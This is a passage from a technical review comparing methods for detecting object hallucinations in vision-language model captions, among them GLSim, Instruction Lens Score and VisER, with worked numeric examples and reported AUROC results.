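The formula also doesn't account for whether the class that receives the attention matches the word. Suppose an image has four classes and a word places 20% of its attention on the image, with 85% of that on one class and 5% on each of the others. SAE is then 0.42, and R is 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.12. R is the same whether the word is "cake" and the main class is a cake, or the word is "chair" and the main class is a wall that contains an attention sink.

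Segmentation takes extra time, but the groups of image tokens do not have to be exact. Song and colleagues also used SAE to redirect attention while the model generated captions, which cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 47.9% to 24.2%. When they randomly reassigned 20% of the image tokens to other groups, the share rose only to 27.3%. They did not repeat this test for detection.

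### Reading what the model attended to

Wang and colleagues check whether the attended patches match the word. Their logit-lens consistency check uses layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where they found that object words attend most to the image. They skip words that give the image less than 15% of their attention in these layers, since those are unlikely to name objects. For each remaining word, they find the three image tokens with the most attention and use the logit lens to read the most probable word at each. They accept the mention as real if what they read is close enough in meaning to the object word, so "vehicle" can support "car".

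For a real suitcase, the lens returned word fragments such as "suit" and "lug" at the attended patches. For a hallucinated phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to "phone". On captions of 500 COCO images, the check had an F1 of 0.79, while Internal Confidence and SVAR each had 0.68. The check needs no training, but it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a ranking, so its result cannot be compared with the AUROCs of other detectors.

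The check avoids a weakness of Internal Confidence, which accepts a match anywhere in the image, even in a patch the model did not attend to when generating the word. It also depends less on whether hallucinated words have scattered attention. Wang and colleagues found that attention converged on specific regions for both real and hallucinated objects, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that it scattered for hallucinated ones. Differences between layers may explain part of this disagreement, since Nguyen and colleagues found the clearest contrast in the early and middle layers.

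### Look-alikes and small objects

The main difficulty for this view is that a region can resemble the hallucinated object. In examples from *VisER* (2026), an elevated rail structure is associated with a hallucinated "train", and a dining scene gives moderate visual support to hallucinated "chairs". To estimate how common such cases are, Wang and colleagues masked the patches that a hallucinated word attended to and had LLaVA describe the picture again. The word disappeared in about two thirds of cases, which they attribute to ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. In the rest, the word remained and the attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to learned associations between objects.

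The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because a new description can leave out a word for reasons unrelated to the mask. Still, it conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations come mainly from language patterns rather than the visual side. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports that masking the relevant regions lowers the probability of hallucinated words less than that of real ones. Both findings can be true if hallucinated words often depend on a region, but less than real words do.

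A detector can still catch a hallucination that depends on a region. For example, the model may call a blurry shape a phone while the lens decodes that patch as something else. But if the patch's vector resembles that of a phone, Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and CGC will all tend to miss the mistake. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five white-box detectors, including Internal Confidence and Contextual Lens, beat the black-box ones by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPR on hallucinations that persisted with a blank image. On hallucinations that changed when the image was removed, they had no consistent advantage, and some were up to 0.11 worse.

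Small objects cause the opposite error. Suppose a real cup covers three patches, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the word "cup", while all other patches have 0.2. CGC averages 29 patches and gives (3 × 0.6 + 26 × 0.2) / 29 = 0.24. A leather seat that covers 29 patches with a similarity of 0.35 to "handbag" scores 0.35, so the hallucinated handbag outranks the real cup. Contextual Lens ranks them correctly, 0.6 against 0.35, but a single misleading patch is enough to give an absent object a high score.

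ADS has a similar problem, because the filter that drops isolated sinks can also drop a small object. Nguyen and colleagues say their use of attention strength preserves small objects, but the filter removes blobs by size, regardless of how much attention they receive. When they varied the share of patches averaged by CGC between 1% and 20%, its AUROC stayed between 81.4% and 83.9%. Those scores cover all objects together, so they could hide opposite effects on large and small ones.

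### How local a patch's vector is

An image token's hidden vector is never purely local, although all the scores computed from hidden vectors rely on the assumption that the token describes its own patch. CLIP's encoder mixes information across all the patches before the language model receives them, and the language model then mixes each image token with earlier ones. The lens also tends to work only after much of this mixing. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens inside a plate were uninformative in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

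*Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the connection between a token and its region is often lost. It cites a finding that VLMs perform just as well after half of their image tokens are removed, but this is weak evidence because neighbouring patches often show the same thing. Experiments that remove specific tokens suggest that most information about an object stays near it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the tokens overlapping an object with an average image vector, and three models became worse at naming and locating it. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), removing an object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 in all, hurt identification more than removing 40 random tokens. The same study found signs of whole-image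 properties, such as the number of objects, in background tokens, but cautions that the language model's processing may have produced them.

A low logit-lens probability is also weaker evidence that an object is absent than it seems. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares image tokens with word vectors taken from full sentences instead of with the output layer's fixed rows. Across 15 VLMs, this method produced a description that fitted the image for 68% of tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens, as judged by GPT-5. Internal Confidence may therefore miss objects that the tokens represent. GPT-5 also accepted descriptions of things elsewhere in the image, so the tokens counted in the 68% do not necessarily describe their own patches.

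The prefix also influences Contextual Lens and CGC, which use the vector at the object word. The earlier words help Contextual Lens tell a green jacket from green hair, but they can also change how well "table" matches a patch. Internal Confidence avoids the prefix, but its image tokens still mix information from different patches. In the party photograph, a token over the cake might carry enough information about the whole scene to raise the probability of "table", and the local score would then repeat the global score's mistake.

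## The view that the two scores should be added

Park and Li argue that a detector should compute a region-based score and a whole-image score and add them. A region-based score alone can be high for a handbag when the region shows a leather seat. A whole-image score alone can be high for any object that suits a party when the image shows one, even if the object is absent. Their combined score, GLSim (Global-Local Similarity), is a weighted sum of two cosine similarities, so strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of the other.

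### How GLSim computes its score

GLSim uses the hidden vectors of the image tokens, the last prompt token and the object word. The first two come from the same layer, l, and the third comes from layer l′, which can be different. The calculation has four steps.

1. Apply the logit lens to every image token v_i at layer l, read off the probability of the object word o, and keep the K patches where it is highest:

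   p_i(o) = softmax(W_U · h_l(v_i))_o

2. Average the cosine similarity between the object word and those K patches. This is the local score:

   s_local(o) = (1/K) Σ_i cos(h_l(v_i), h_l′(o)), over the K chosen patches

3. Take the cosine similarity between the object word and the last prompt token, r. This is the global score:

   s_global(o) = cos(h_l(r), h_l′(o))

4. Add the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

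   s_GLSim(o) = w × s_global(o) + (1 − w) × s_local(o)

A high sum suggests that the object is in the image. All the vectors needed to compute the scores exist as soon as the model has processed the object word, so a program could flag the word while the model is still writing the caption.

GLSim uses the lens probabilities only to choose the patches. This is its main difference from Internal Confidence, which uses the highest lens probability as the score. Park and Li found that the lens can be overconfident, giving a hallucinated word a high probability at an unrelated patch. GLSim still includes such a patch in the average, but the patch raises the local score only if its vector points in a similar direction to the object word's vector.

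The formula simplifies in a revealing way. With a hat for a vector divided by its own length, the whole score becomes a single dot product:

s_GLSim(o) = ô · [w r̂ + ((1 − w)/K) Σ_i v̂_i]

GLSim therefore compares the object word with a blend of the last prompt token and the chosen patches. With w = 0.6 and K = 32, the prompt token has a weight of 0.6 and each patch 0.4 / 32 = 0.0125. Both scores use the object word's vector ô, so if the prefix changes ô to resemble the whole blend more closely, both scores rise and adding them does not correct for the change.

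### The dining table and the handbag in numbers

The two running examples, with invented numbers, show how the sum is meant to work. Suppose each picture has only four patches, K is 2 and w is 0.6.

For "dining table" at the party, the lens gives the four patches probabilities of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. GLSim always keeps K patches, so it keeps the first two despite their tiny probabilities. Their cosine similarities with the object word are 0.12 and 0.08, so the local score is 0.10. For "handbag", GLSim keeps two patches on the motorcycle's leather seat, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. Their similarities are 0.50 and 0.40, so the local score is 0.45.

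The global scores are the other way round, at 0.45 for the table and 0.10 for the handbag. With four real objects added, the scores are:

| Mention | Label | Global | Local | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | real | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| cake | real | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| person (party) | real | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| person (street) | real | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| dining table | hallucinated | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
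| handbag | hallucinated | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The global score ranks the table above both people, and the local score ranks the handbag above both people. Each score therefore orders six of the eight pairs of real and hallucinated mentions correctly, an AUROC of 75%. The fused score orders all eight correctly, and a threshold of 0.35 separates the two classes. In this example, any weight w between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same AUROC.

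The correction works because each hallucination has one very low score. If the patches around the cake looked slightly more like a table and the local score rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the table's fused score would be 0.39, higher than either person's. The sum can also reject a real object. A surfboard in plain view in a kitchen might have a local score of 0.60 and a global score of 0.05. Its fused score would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.27, lower than the hallucinated table's original 0.31.

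### Why the last prompt token represents the scene

The last token of "Describe this image in detail" can plausibly represent a photograph because, in LLaVA, it comes after the image and can attend to all of it. Experiments also suggest that VLMs store a summary of the image in the prompt tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked the generated words from attending to the image tokens. The model could still name the prominent objects and describe some basic spatial relationships, so it must have used information already stored in the prompt tokens. When the study instead blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the image, the model no longer gave meaningful answers.

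*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) finds a similar route in question answering. Information passes from the image to the words of the question and from there to the last position. In most tasks, little information passes directly from the image to the last position.

Neither experiment tested whether similarity to the last prompt token indicates that an object is present. Park and Li did, by comparing it with two other vectors that could stand for the whole image. The AUROCs on COCO were:

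| Vector compared with the object word | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Average over all image tokens | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Last image token | 65.9% | 56.2% |

The last image token can also attend to the whole image, but it represents one corner patch. Averaging over all the image tokens gives every patch equal weight, so a small object barely affects the result.

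It is still unclear why the last prompt token works well. The best results for LLaVA-1.5-7B use this token's vector from the final layer, where the model also uses it to choose the first word of the caption, so the vector is very unlikely to be purely a summary of the scene. The token also comes immediately before the caption, so its similarity to an object word might fall as the caption goes on, whatever the image shows. Since hallucinations tend to come late in the caption, a score that fell in this way would be good at detecting them without measuring how well the object fits the scene.

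### Results on COCO and Objects365

Park and Li took 5,000 images each from the validation sets of COCO and Objects365, a dataset that labels 365 kinds of object and has more labels per image than COCO. Four VLMs described the images in up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Park and Li then labelled the object mentions using CHAIR's matching method.

The table compares GLSim's AUROC with that of the best of five other detectors: NLL, entropy, Internal Confidence, SVAR and Contextual Lens.

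| Model | COCO, GLSim | COCO, best other | Objects365, GLSim | Objects365, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7% | 75.4% (Contextual Lens) | 72.6% | 68.7% (Internal Confidence) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.8% | 78.7% (Contextual Lens) | 70.4% | 65.5% (Internal Confidence) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 87.0% | 84.9% (Contextual Lens) | 74.8% | 71.0% (SVAR) |
| Shikra | 83.0% | 70.7% (SVAR) | 69.7% | 64.4% (Internal Confidence) |

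GLSim led by 2.1 to 12.3 points on COCO and by 3.8 to 5.3 points on Objects365. Its standard deviations across three random seeds were at most 1.0 point. It also scored highest on COCO with five more VLMs, with scores from 73.2% on InternVL3-8B to 85.0% on InstructBLIP. In Chen and colleagues' later re-run, however, the simple attention sums matched it or scored slightly higher.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AUROC was lower on Objects365 than on COCO by 11.1 points for GLSim, 12.2 for Contextual Lens and 9.8 for SVAR, but by 4.2 for Internal Confidence and 0.8 for NLL. The higher rate of hallucinated mentions on Objects365 (41%, compared with 22% on COCO) does not explain the drop, because AUROC does not depend on how common each class is. Noisier labels could explain part of it, though they should have hurt every detector. The three detectors that lost most all use hidden vectors or attention at the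 object word, which the prefix influences, so they may depend on something about COCO captions that carries over poorly to Objects365.

### How much the sum adds

On COCO, Park and Li also tested the two halves of GLSim separately, and tried a local score that uses only the single best patch:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Local, best patch | 76.5% | 73.1% |
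| Local, K patches | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Global + local, best patch | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Global + local, K patches | 83.7% | 83.0% |

With K patches, the sum beat the better of the two scores alone by 4.4 points on LLaVA and 4.1 on Shikra. On LLaVA, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by about a fifth, from 20.7% to 16.3%. The gain on Shikra is less certain, because in other comparisons in the same paper its global score is 79.8% and its fused score is 82.0%, which would make the gain 2.2 points.

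Only part of GLSim's lead over other detectors comes from adding the two scores. On LLaVA, GLSim beat Contextual Lens, the strongest rival, by 8.3 points, and the global score alone beat it by 3.9. GLSim's lead over Internal Confidence was 10.8 points, slightly more than half of which came from better region-level scoring. Scoring the lens's best patch by cosine similarity instead of probability raised the AUROC from 72.9% to 76.5%, and averaging over 32 patches raised it to 78.8%. Adding the global score then raised it to 83.7%.

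Adding the two scores still helps without cosine similarity. When Park and Li used the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors instead, the combined score beat the better of the two individual scores by 3.8 points on LLaVA and 4.1 on Shikra. The gain does depend on which scores are combined, since some other pairings of a global and a local score produced almost no improvement.

These tests cover two models and one dataset. The paper doesn't report the two scores separately on Objects365, so readers can't tell how much of GLSim's smaller lead there comes from adding them.

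### Choosing the patches, the weight and the layers

GLSim has four settings for each model, and Park and Li chose them on a separate validation set:

| Setting | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches (K) | 32 | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| Weight (w) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Layer of image and prompt tokens (l) | 32 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| Layer of object word (l′) | 31 | 38 | 30 | 27 |

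In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a K of 32 selects about 6% of the image's 576 patches. A smaller K can miss part of the object, while a larger one includes patches that show something else. The best K must vary from object to object, since a distant cup covers a few patches and a bus may cover hundreds, but GLSim uses the same K for both.

The way patches are selected matters as much as the number kept. Selecting them by attention gave a local AUROC of 66.3% on LLaVA, because the attention often fell on irrelevant regions. Selecting them by cosine similarity gave 76.2%, compared with 78.8% for the logit lens. The lens may do better because it is partly separate from the cosine similarity used to score the patches. If cosine similarity both selects and scores them, any patch that happens to resemble the object word is included and raises the average, whereas the lens can exclude that patch. Giving more weight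 to patches with higher lens probabilities lowered the AUROC to 75.8%.

The AUROC rose as the global score's weight, w, increased to 0.6, then fell. This doesn't mean that the global score is more informative, because a score's influence on the ranking also depends on how much it varies. Suppose the global scores of most mentions lie within 0.1 of one another and the local scores within 0.3. With w = 0.6, the global score can change the sum by up to 0.06 and the local score by up to 0.12, so the local score has twice the influence despite its smaller weight.

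A weight of 0.6 doesn't suit every model. Chen and colleagues' main test included four VLMs for which Park and Li had published no settings, so they searched for settings using 500 labelled COCO images. The best weight ranged from 0.3 for Qwen3VL-8B to 0.8 for InstructBLIP-7B and InternVL2-8B. On Objects365, the best weights for the same four models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, the best weight was 0.7 on COCO and 0.1 on Objects365, so the combined score depended mostly on the global score on COCO and almost entirely on the local score on Objects365. The global score may be less useful in the more crowded scenes of Objects365. The best weights may also have changed because four settings were chosen at once and several combinations may do about equally well.

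The choice of layers is the largest part of the search, since LLaVA-1.5-7B alone has 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of image and word layers. With the image layer fixed at 32, the AUROC improved as the object word's layer got later, up to layer 31, and then dropped slightly. Park and Li suggest that later layers hold a more refined representation of the word's meaning.

GLSim needs labelled data to set up, although it is training-free, as Park and Li call it, in the sense that nobody fits a classifier or changes the VLM's weights. Choosing l, l′, K and w by AUROC requires mentions already labelled as real or hallucinated. A user who wants a yes-or-no answer also has to set the threshold τ, and Park and Li chose theirs by maximizing F1, which again requires labels. A few hundred labelled images may be enough, as in Chen and colleagues' search, but a user with no labels for a new model or a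 new type of image has no reliable way to choose these settings.

### Attributes and relations

Park and Li also tested GLSim on errors about objects that are in the image. An attribute hallucination gives an object a wrong property, as in "a red car" when the car is blue. A relational hallucination misstates how objects are arranged, as in "a cat sitting on a table" when the cat is under it.

COCO has no labels for such errors, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the captions that three VLMs wrote for 500 COCO images. They computed GLSim for each token and averaged the scores over the whole phrase. The AUROCs below include the best of the same five rival detectors:

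| Model | Attributes, GLSim | Attributes, best other | Relations, GLSim | Relations, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.2% | 74.2% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.1% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.1% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 64.9% |

GLSim came first in all six comparisons, but by smaller margins than in most of the object tests. On relations with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the margin was under one point. The labels are uncertain because GPT-4o can also misread an image. Park and Li describe them as pseudo ground truth and say the field needs proper benchmarks for these errors.

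There are also reasons to expect the method to do worse on attributes and relations. If "a red car" describes a blue car, only "red" is wrong, and averaging over the phrase mixes its score with those of two correct words. The phrase "a cat sitting on a table" is harder still when the picture contains both a cat and a table. The patches that show them match the words, and both objects suit the scene, so neither half of GLSim directly measures whether the cat is on the table. The AUROCs of about 70% may partly reflect phrases that GPT-4o marked as wrong because one of the objects was missing. The researchers did not test the global and local scores separately on these errors, so it is unclear whether adding them helped.

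### Why the sum might work

Park and Li conclude from the component tests that the two scores are complementary, with the global score capturing the meaning of the scene and the local score capturing detail in particular regions. The tests show that each score contains information the other lacks, since otherwise no weighting could have raised the AUROC by four points, but they don't show that this information is about scenes and regions.

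A simpler explanation is that averaging reduces noise. The global and local scores might be two imperfect measurements of the same quantity, such as how strongly the image as a whole supports the word, and combining them would tend to give a better estimate than either alone. This is plausible because the local score uses image tokens that already contain information from other patches.

That shared quantity could be position in the caption. In Chen and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a word's position alone reached an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 83.5% for GLSim. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they deleted the preceding sentences and attributed about 67% of the resulting change in GLSim's score to position.

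One way to tell these explanations apart would be to add two global scores, or two local ones, that are each about as accurate as GLSim's global and local scores. If those sums also gained four points, the gain would not depend on combining the two types. Park and Li don't report this comparison, since all of their sums pair a global score with a local one.

Another way to test the complementary view would be to count the pairs that the sum corrects and the pairs it gets wrong. The 4.4-point gain on LLaVA is a net figure. Compared with the global score alone, the sum might have corrected the order of 5% of all pairs and reversed 0.6% that were right, or it might have corrected 12% and reversed 7.6%. If the complementary view is correct, the corrected pairs should mostly involve hallucinations like the dining table, which suit the scene but match no region, and few correct pairs should be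 reversed. Park and Li use selected pictures to show each score correcting the other, but they do not count how often either correction occurs, or how often one score reverses a correct ranking by the other.

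## The view that one signal should check the other

A weighted sum lets a strong score make up for a weak one, which helps when the weak score is wrong. But if a hallucinated object fits the scene very well, its global score can outweigh the lack of visual evidence. Two detectors from 2026, Instruction Lens Score and VisER, therefore use one signal to limit the influence of another. The simplest way is to multiply the two signals.

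Suppose a hallucinated dining table has a global score of 0.8 and a local score of 0.3, and a real chair has a global score of 0.5 and a local score of 0.6. The sum below uses the weight of 0.6 that Park and Li chose for most of their models.

| Mention | Label | Global | Local | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dining table | hallucinated | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| chair | real | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

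The sum ranks the table above the chair, and the product ranks it below.

Any w below 0.5 would also rank the chair first in this case. But suppose the caption also mentions a hallucinated handbag with the opposite scores, 0.3 global and 0.8 local. The chair ranks above the handbag only if w is above 0.5, so no weight ranks it above both hallucinations. Multiplying the scores does, because the handbag's product is also 0.24. Multiplying favours mentions with two moderate scores over mentions with one high and one low score.

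### When multiplying goes wrong

The same property causes errors on small objects. Suppose a real cup at the back of a kitchen has a global score of 0.8 but a local score of only 0.1, and a hallucinated book scores 0.4 on both. The sum correctly ranks the cup higher (0.52 against 0.40), but the product ranks the book higher (0.16 against 0.08).

Chen and colleagues suggest that VLMs hallucinate small objects more often because small objects are harder to recognise. A detector that tends to flag small objects as hallucinated may therefore do well on average, even though it wrongly flags some that are really there. A visually impaired user may especially want to hear about those objects.

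*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be an example of this failure. The method adjusts a VLM's answers to yes-or-no questions using the geometric mean of two scores from a separate object detector. One score measures how well a region matches the object's name, and the other measures whether differently worded queries find the same region. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 79.91% to 83.08% on a test whose absent objects often appear alongside the ones in the picture, but fell from 90.33% to 88.54% when the absent objects were random. Ren and colleagues suggest that the method wrongly rejected real objects with weak support. The detector may also have missed some of these objects entirely, in which case a different formula would not have helped much.

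Multiplying probabilities from several programs can give worse results than using any one of the programs alone. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) tested this with four programs that recognised handwritten characters, each of which gave a probability for every possible character. Alone, the programs got between 90.85% and 94.77% of the characters right. Adding their probabilities raised accuracy to 98.05%, but multiplying them lowered it to 84.69%, because one program could rule out the right character by giving it a probability of zero.

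Kittler and colleagues also showed that errors in the probabilities distort a product more than a sum. If the correct values are 0.50 and 0.05 but a program estimates the second as 0.02, the product falls by 60% and the sum by about 5%. Local scores for small objects are low and noisy, so multiplying by them carries the same risk.

With only two classifiers and two classes, the choice can make no difference. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved an equivalence between the arithmetic and geometric means for this case. The algebra is short if each classifier's probabilities for "real" and "hallucinated" add up to 1. Let p and q be the two probabilities of "real". The product rule accepts the object if

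p × q > (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to p + q > 1, which is the sum rule.

Hallucination detectors apply only part of the product rule, because they multiply the support for "real" and ignore the support for "hallucinated". This changes the ranking in the first example. If the scores are probabilities, the two signals are independent within each class, and both classes are equally common, then the odds that the table is real are (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.7) = 1.7, and the odds for the chair are (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5. The full rule therefore ranks the table first, as the sum did. Multiplying the raw scores is better only if a low score is more trustworthy than a high one. That is plausible for the party, where almost anything festive gets a high global score, but not for the cup.

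Multiplication also requires positive scores. Cosine similarities can be negative, and two poor scores of −0.2 and −0.3 would multiply to 0.06, which is higher than the 0.04 from better scores of 0.1 and 0.4.

### Instruction Lens Score

In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use prompt tokens to check image patches, which can be misleading. In a skiing photograph, the logit lens showed support for a hallucinated "bag" at the image tokens. At the prompt tokens, it showed a low probability for "bag" but still picked up people, snow and skis. They conclude that prompt tokens filter out misleading visual information.

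In LLaVA, the prompt tokens are well suited to this because they can use information from the whole image but not from the prefix. The method has five steps.

1. Apply the logit lens to the vector z_j of every prompt token, taken from the second-to-last layer, and keep the highest probability it gives to the object word:

   c(o) = max over j of softmax(W_U · z_j / T)_o

   The temperature T is 10. Dividing the logits by 10 makes the probabilities more even, which reduces the effect of overconfident predictions.

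2. Multiply this confidence by Park and Li's local score. The result is the calibrated local score:

   s_cal(o) = c(o) × s_local(o)

3. Take the four prompt tokens that give the object word the highest probabilities and average their vectors into z̄. Then measure how close the object word's own vector is to that average:

   s_con(o) = 2 − |h(o) − z̄| / |h(o)|

   The 2 is there to keep the score positive.

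4. Multiply s_con by p̄(o), the average probability of the object word at those four tokens. The result is the context-consistency score.

5. Add the two scores:

   s_Ins(o) = 0.4 × s_cal(o) + 0.6 × p̄(o) × s_con(o)

A high total suggests a real object. The totals are tiny because the temperature spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0000094.

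Although the last step is a weighted sum, the check applies to all of it. Both c and p̄ measure how strongly the prompt tokens point to the object word. If they were equal, the formula would become

s_Ins(o) = c(o) × [0.4 × s_local(o) + 0.6 × s_con(o)]

This is a weighted sum of a local score and a global score, multiplied by another factor. If the prompt tokens give the word almost no probability, the mention's score is close to zero regardless of what the patches show.

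Lai and colleagues tested the parts separately on COCO. The AUROCs were:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Local score | 74.20% | 65.43% |
| Prompt-token confidence | 80.41% | 77.06% |
| Local score × confidence | 84.31% | 79.83% |
| Context-consistency score | 82.72% | 79.07% |
| Local score + s_con, no multipliers | 84.46% | 79.55% |
| Full score | 86.93% | 81.02% |

Multiplying the local score by the confidence added 10.1 points on LLaVA and 14.4 on Qwen3-VL. Most of this gain comes from the confidence being the better detector, since the product beat the confidence alone by only 3.9 and 2.8 points. The local score also started lower here than in Park and Li's own test, where it reached 78.8% on LLaVA.

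The fifth row is the most informative about whether to add or multiply. A sum with no multipliers did about as well as the local score times the confidence. Using both multipliers improved that sum by 2.5 points on LLaVA and 1.5 on Qwen3-VL. On LLaVA, multiplying only the local score lowered the result slightly, to 84.07%, while multiplying only s_con raised it to 85.46%. The check therefore seems to help, but by much less than the jump from 74.20% suggests.

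The last step, adding the context-consistency score to the calibrated local score, gained 2.6 points on LLaVA and 1.2 on Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either score across three random seeds (1.4 and 1.9 points). It is also uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the calibrated local score as 77.16% instead of 79.83%, which would make the gain 3.9 points.

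The multiplier also improved other detectors. It raised Internal Confidence from 73.45% to 83.93% on LLaVA, and SVAR, the sum of attention to the image, from 73.97% to 81.44%. The SVAR result is only one point higher than the multiplier's result alone, so attention added little to it.

The method's performance depends on what the prompt contains. The AUROC rose to 89.33% with longer instructions that asked LLaVA to look over the picture before describing it, and fell to 85.63% with shorter ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that more prompt tokens can hold more visual information. On yes-or-no questions, the calibrated local score for LLaVA reached only 59% to 64%, and the context-consistency score 81% to 85%. A question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" already contains the object word, so the lens may find "dog" in the prompt whether or not the picture shows one.

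Lai and colleagues name two main weaknesses. First, the prompt tokens may represent an object by a synonym. A real "couch" could get a low confidence if the tokens represent it as "sofa", and the multiplier would then reduce the whole score. Second, the filtering fails in InstructBLIP, which combines the image with the instruction before the language model receives either. On that model, the lens worked better on the image tokens (80%) than on the prompt tokens (72%), though the full method still reached 85.50%.

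The score takes little time to compute. On LLaVA it took 104.5 milliseconds, compared with 95.2 for GLSim and 1,870 for generating the answer. On Qwen3-VL it took 564.5 milliseconds, about 3% of the time needed to generate the answer.

### VisER

*VisER* starts from a broader problem, which it calls source confounding. A score may show that an object word has strong support inside the model, but not whether that support comes from the object's own patches, the scene, related things in the picture or the prefix.

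Two examples show why the method has two parts. In a bathroom picture, a hallucinated "toothbrush" fits the scene and the preceding words. In a skateboarding picture, poles and the person's movement support a hallucinated "ski", although no patch shows one.

The first part, Visual Evidence, checks whether the patches back up the scene. It has three steps.

1. Measure compatibility, which is Park and Li's global score with both vectors taken from the same layer.
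2. Apply the logit lens to every image token and add up the probabilities p_i of the object word:

   M(o) = Σ_i p_i(o)

3. Turn M into a gate between 0.5 and 1, and multiply the compatibility by it:

   g(o) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M(o)/τ))

   VE(o) = cos(h(r), h(o)) × g(o)

   Here r is the last prompt token, and τ is the average M in a set of 100 images that need no labels.

M is never negative, so the gate cannot fall below 0.5 and can at most halve the compatibility. Suppose the hallucinated table has a compatibility of 0.8 and no patch evidence, and the real chair has a compatibility of 0.5 and a gate of 0.9. The table falls to 0.40 and the chair to 0.45, so the chair correctly ranks higher. If the chair's compatibility were below 0.40, no amount of patch evidence could rank it above the table.

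This soft limit protects small objects. With no patch evidence, the cup at the back of the kitchen would keep half of its 0.8, and the hallucinated book, with a compatibility of 0.4, could not score higher. The cup may still rank below a hallucinated object whose compatibility is closer to its own, because M adds up the probabilities from every patch. Three patches with a probability of 0.30 each give a total of 0.90, while a probability of just 0.002 at each of LLaVA's 576 patches gives 1.15. Many negligible matches can therefore produce a higher gate value than a small object that is clearly visible.

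The second part, Visual Reliance, compares support from the image with support from the prefix.

1. Average the similarity between the object word and all image tokens, giving more weight to tokens where the lens finds the word more probable. The similarities run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Call the average S_img.
2. Compare the object word with each token of the prefix, using the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Average the ten highest similarities, on the same scale, and call the result S_text.
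3. Compute the image's share of the support:

   VR(o) = S_img / (S_img + S_text)

In an invented example, "toothbrush" has an S_img of 0.55 and, after "bathroom" and "sink", an S_text of 0.65, so its VR is 0.46. If "sink", which comes earlier in the caption, had an S_img of 0.65 and an S_text of 0.55, its VR would be 0.54.

S_img measures similarity but not the amount of evidence, because its weights always add up to 1. If the lens gives "ski" a tiny probability in every patch, the patches with the highest probabilities still determine the average. VR can therefore be high for the ski even when there is little evidence for it, so the method also needs VE.

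S_text tends to rise through the caption because a longer prefix offers more tokens to choose from, so the ten best matches can only stay the same or improve. VR therefore tends to be lower for later words, which are more often hallucinated. This may help explain why VR alone still reached 70.9% with a blank image in place of the picture.

The final score is another weighted sum:

s_VisER(o) = α × VE(o) + (1 − α) × VR(o)

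The weight α is 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranges from 0.20 to 0.50 across six models. The AUROCs for the parts, from 500 COCO images, were:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 72.25% | 65.15% |
| Compatibility × gate (VE) | 83.88% | 80.01% |
| Image share of support (VR) | 78.22% | 77.78% |
| Full score | 86.17% | 83.82% |

The gate accounts for most of the improvement, 11.6 points on the smaller model and 14.9 on the larger one. This is a large effect for a number that can vary only by a factor of two. On the smaller model, the gate averaged 0.686 for real objects and 0.559 for hallucinated ones. The compatibility score was again a weak starting point, since Park and Li's version, which uses vectors from two different layers, had reached 79.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The experiment also did not test a plain sum of compatibility and gate, so it shows that patch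 evidence helps but not that it has to act as a multiplier.

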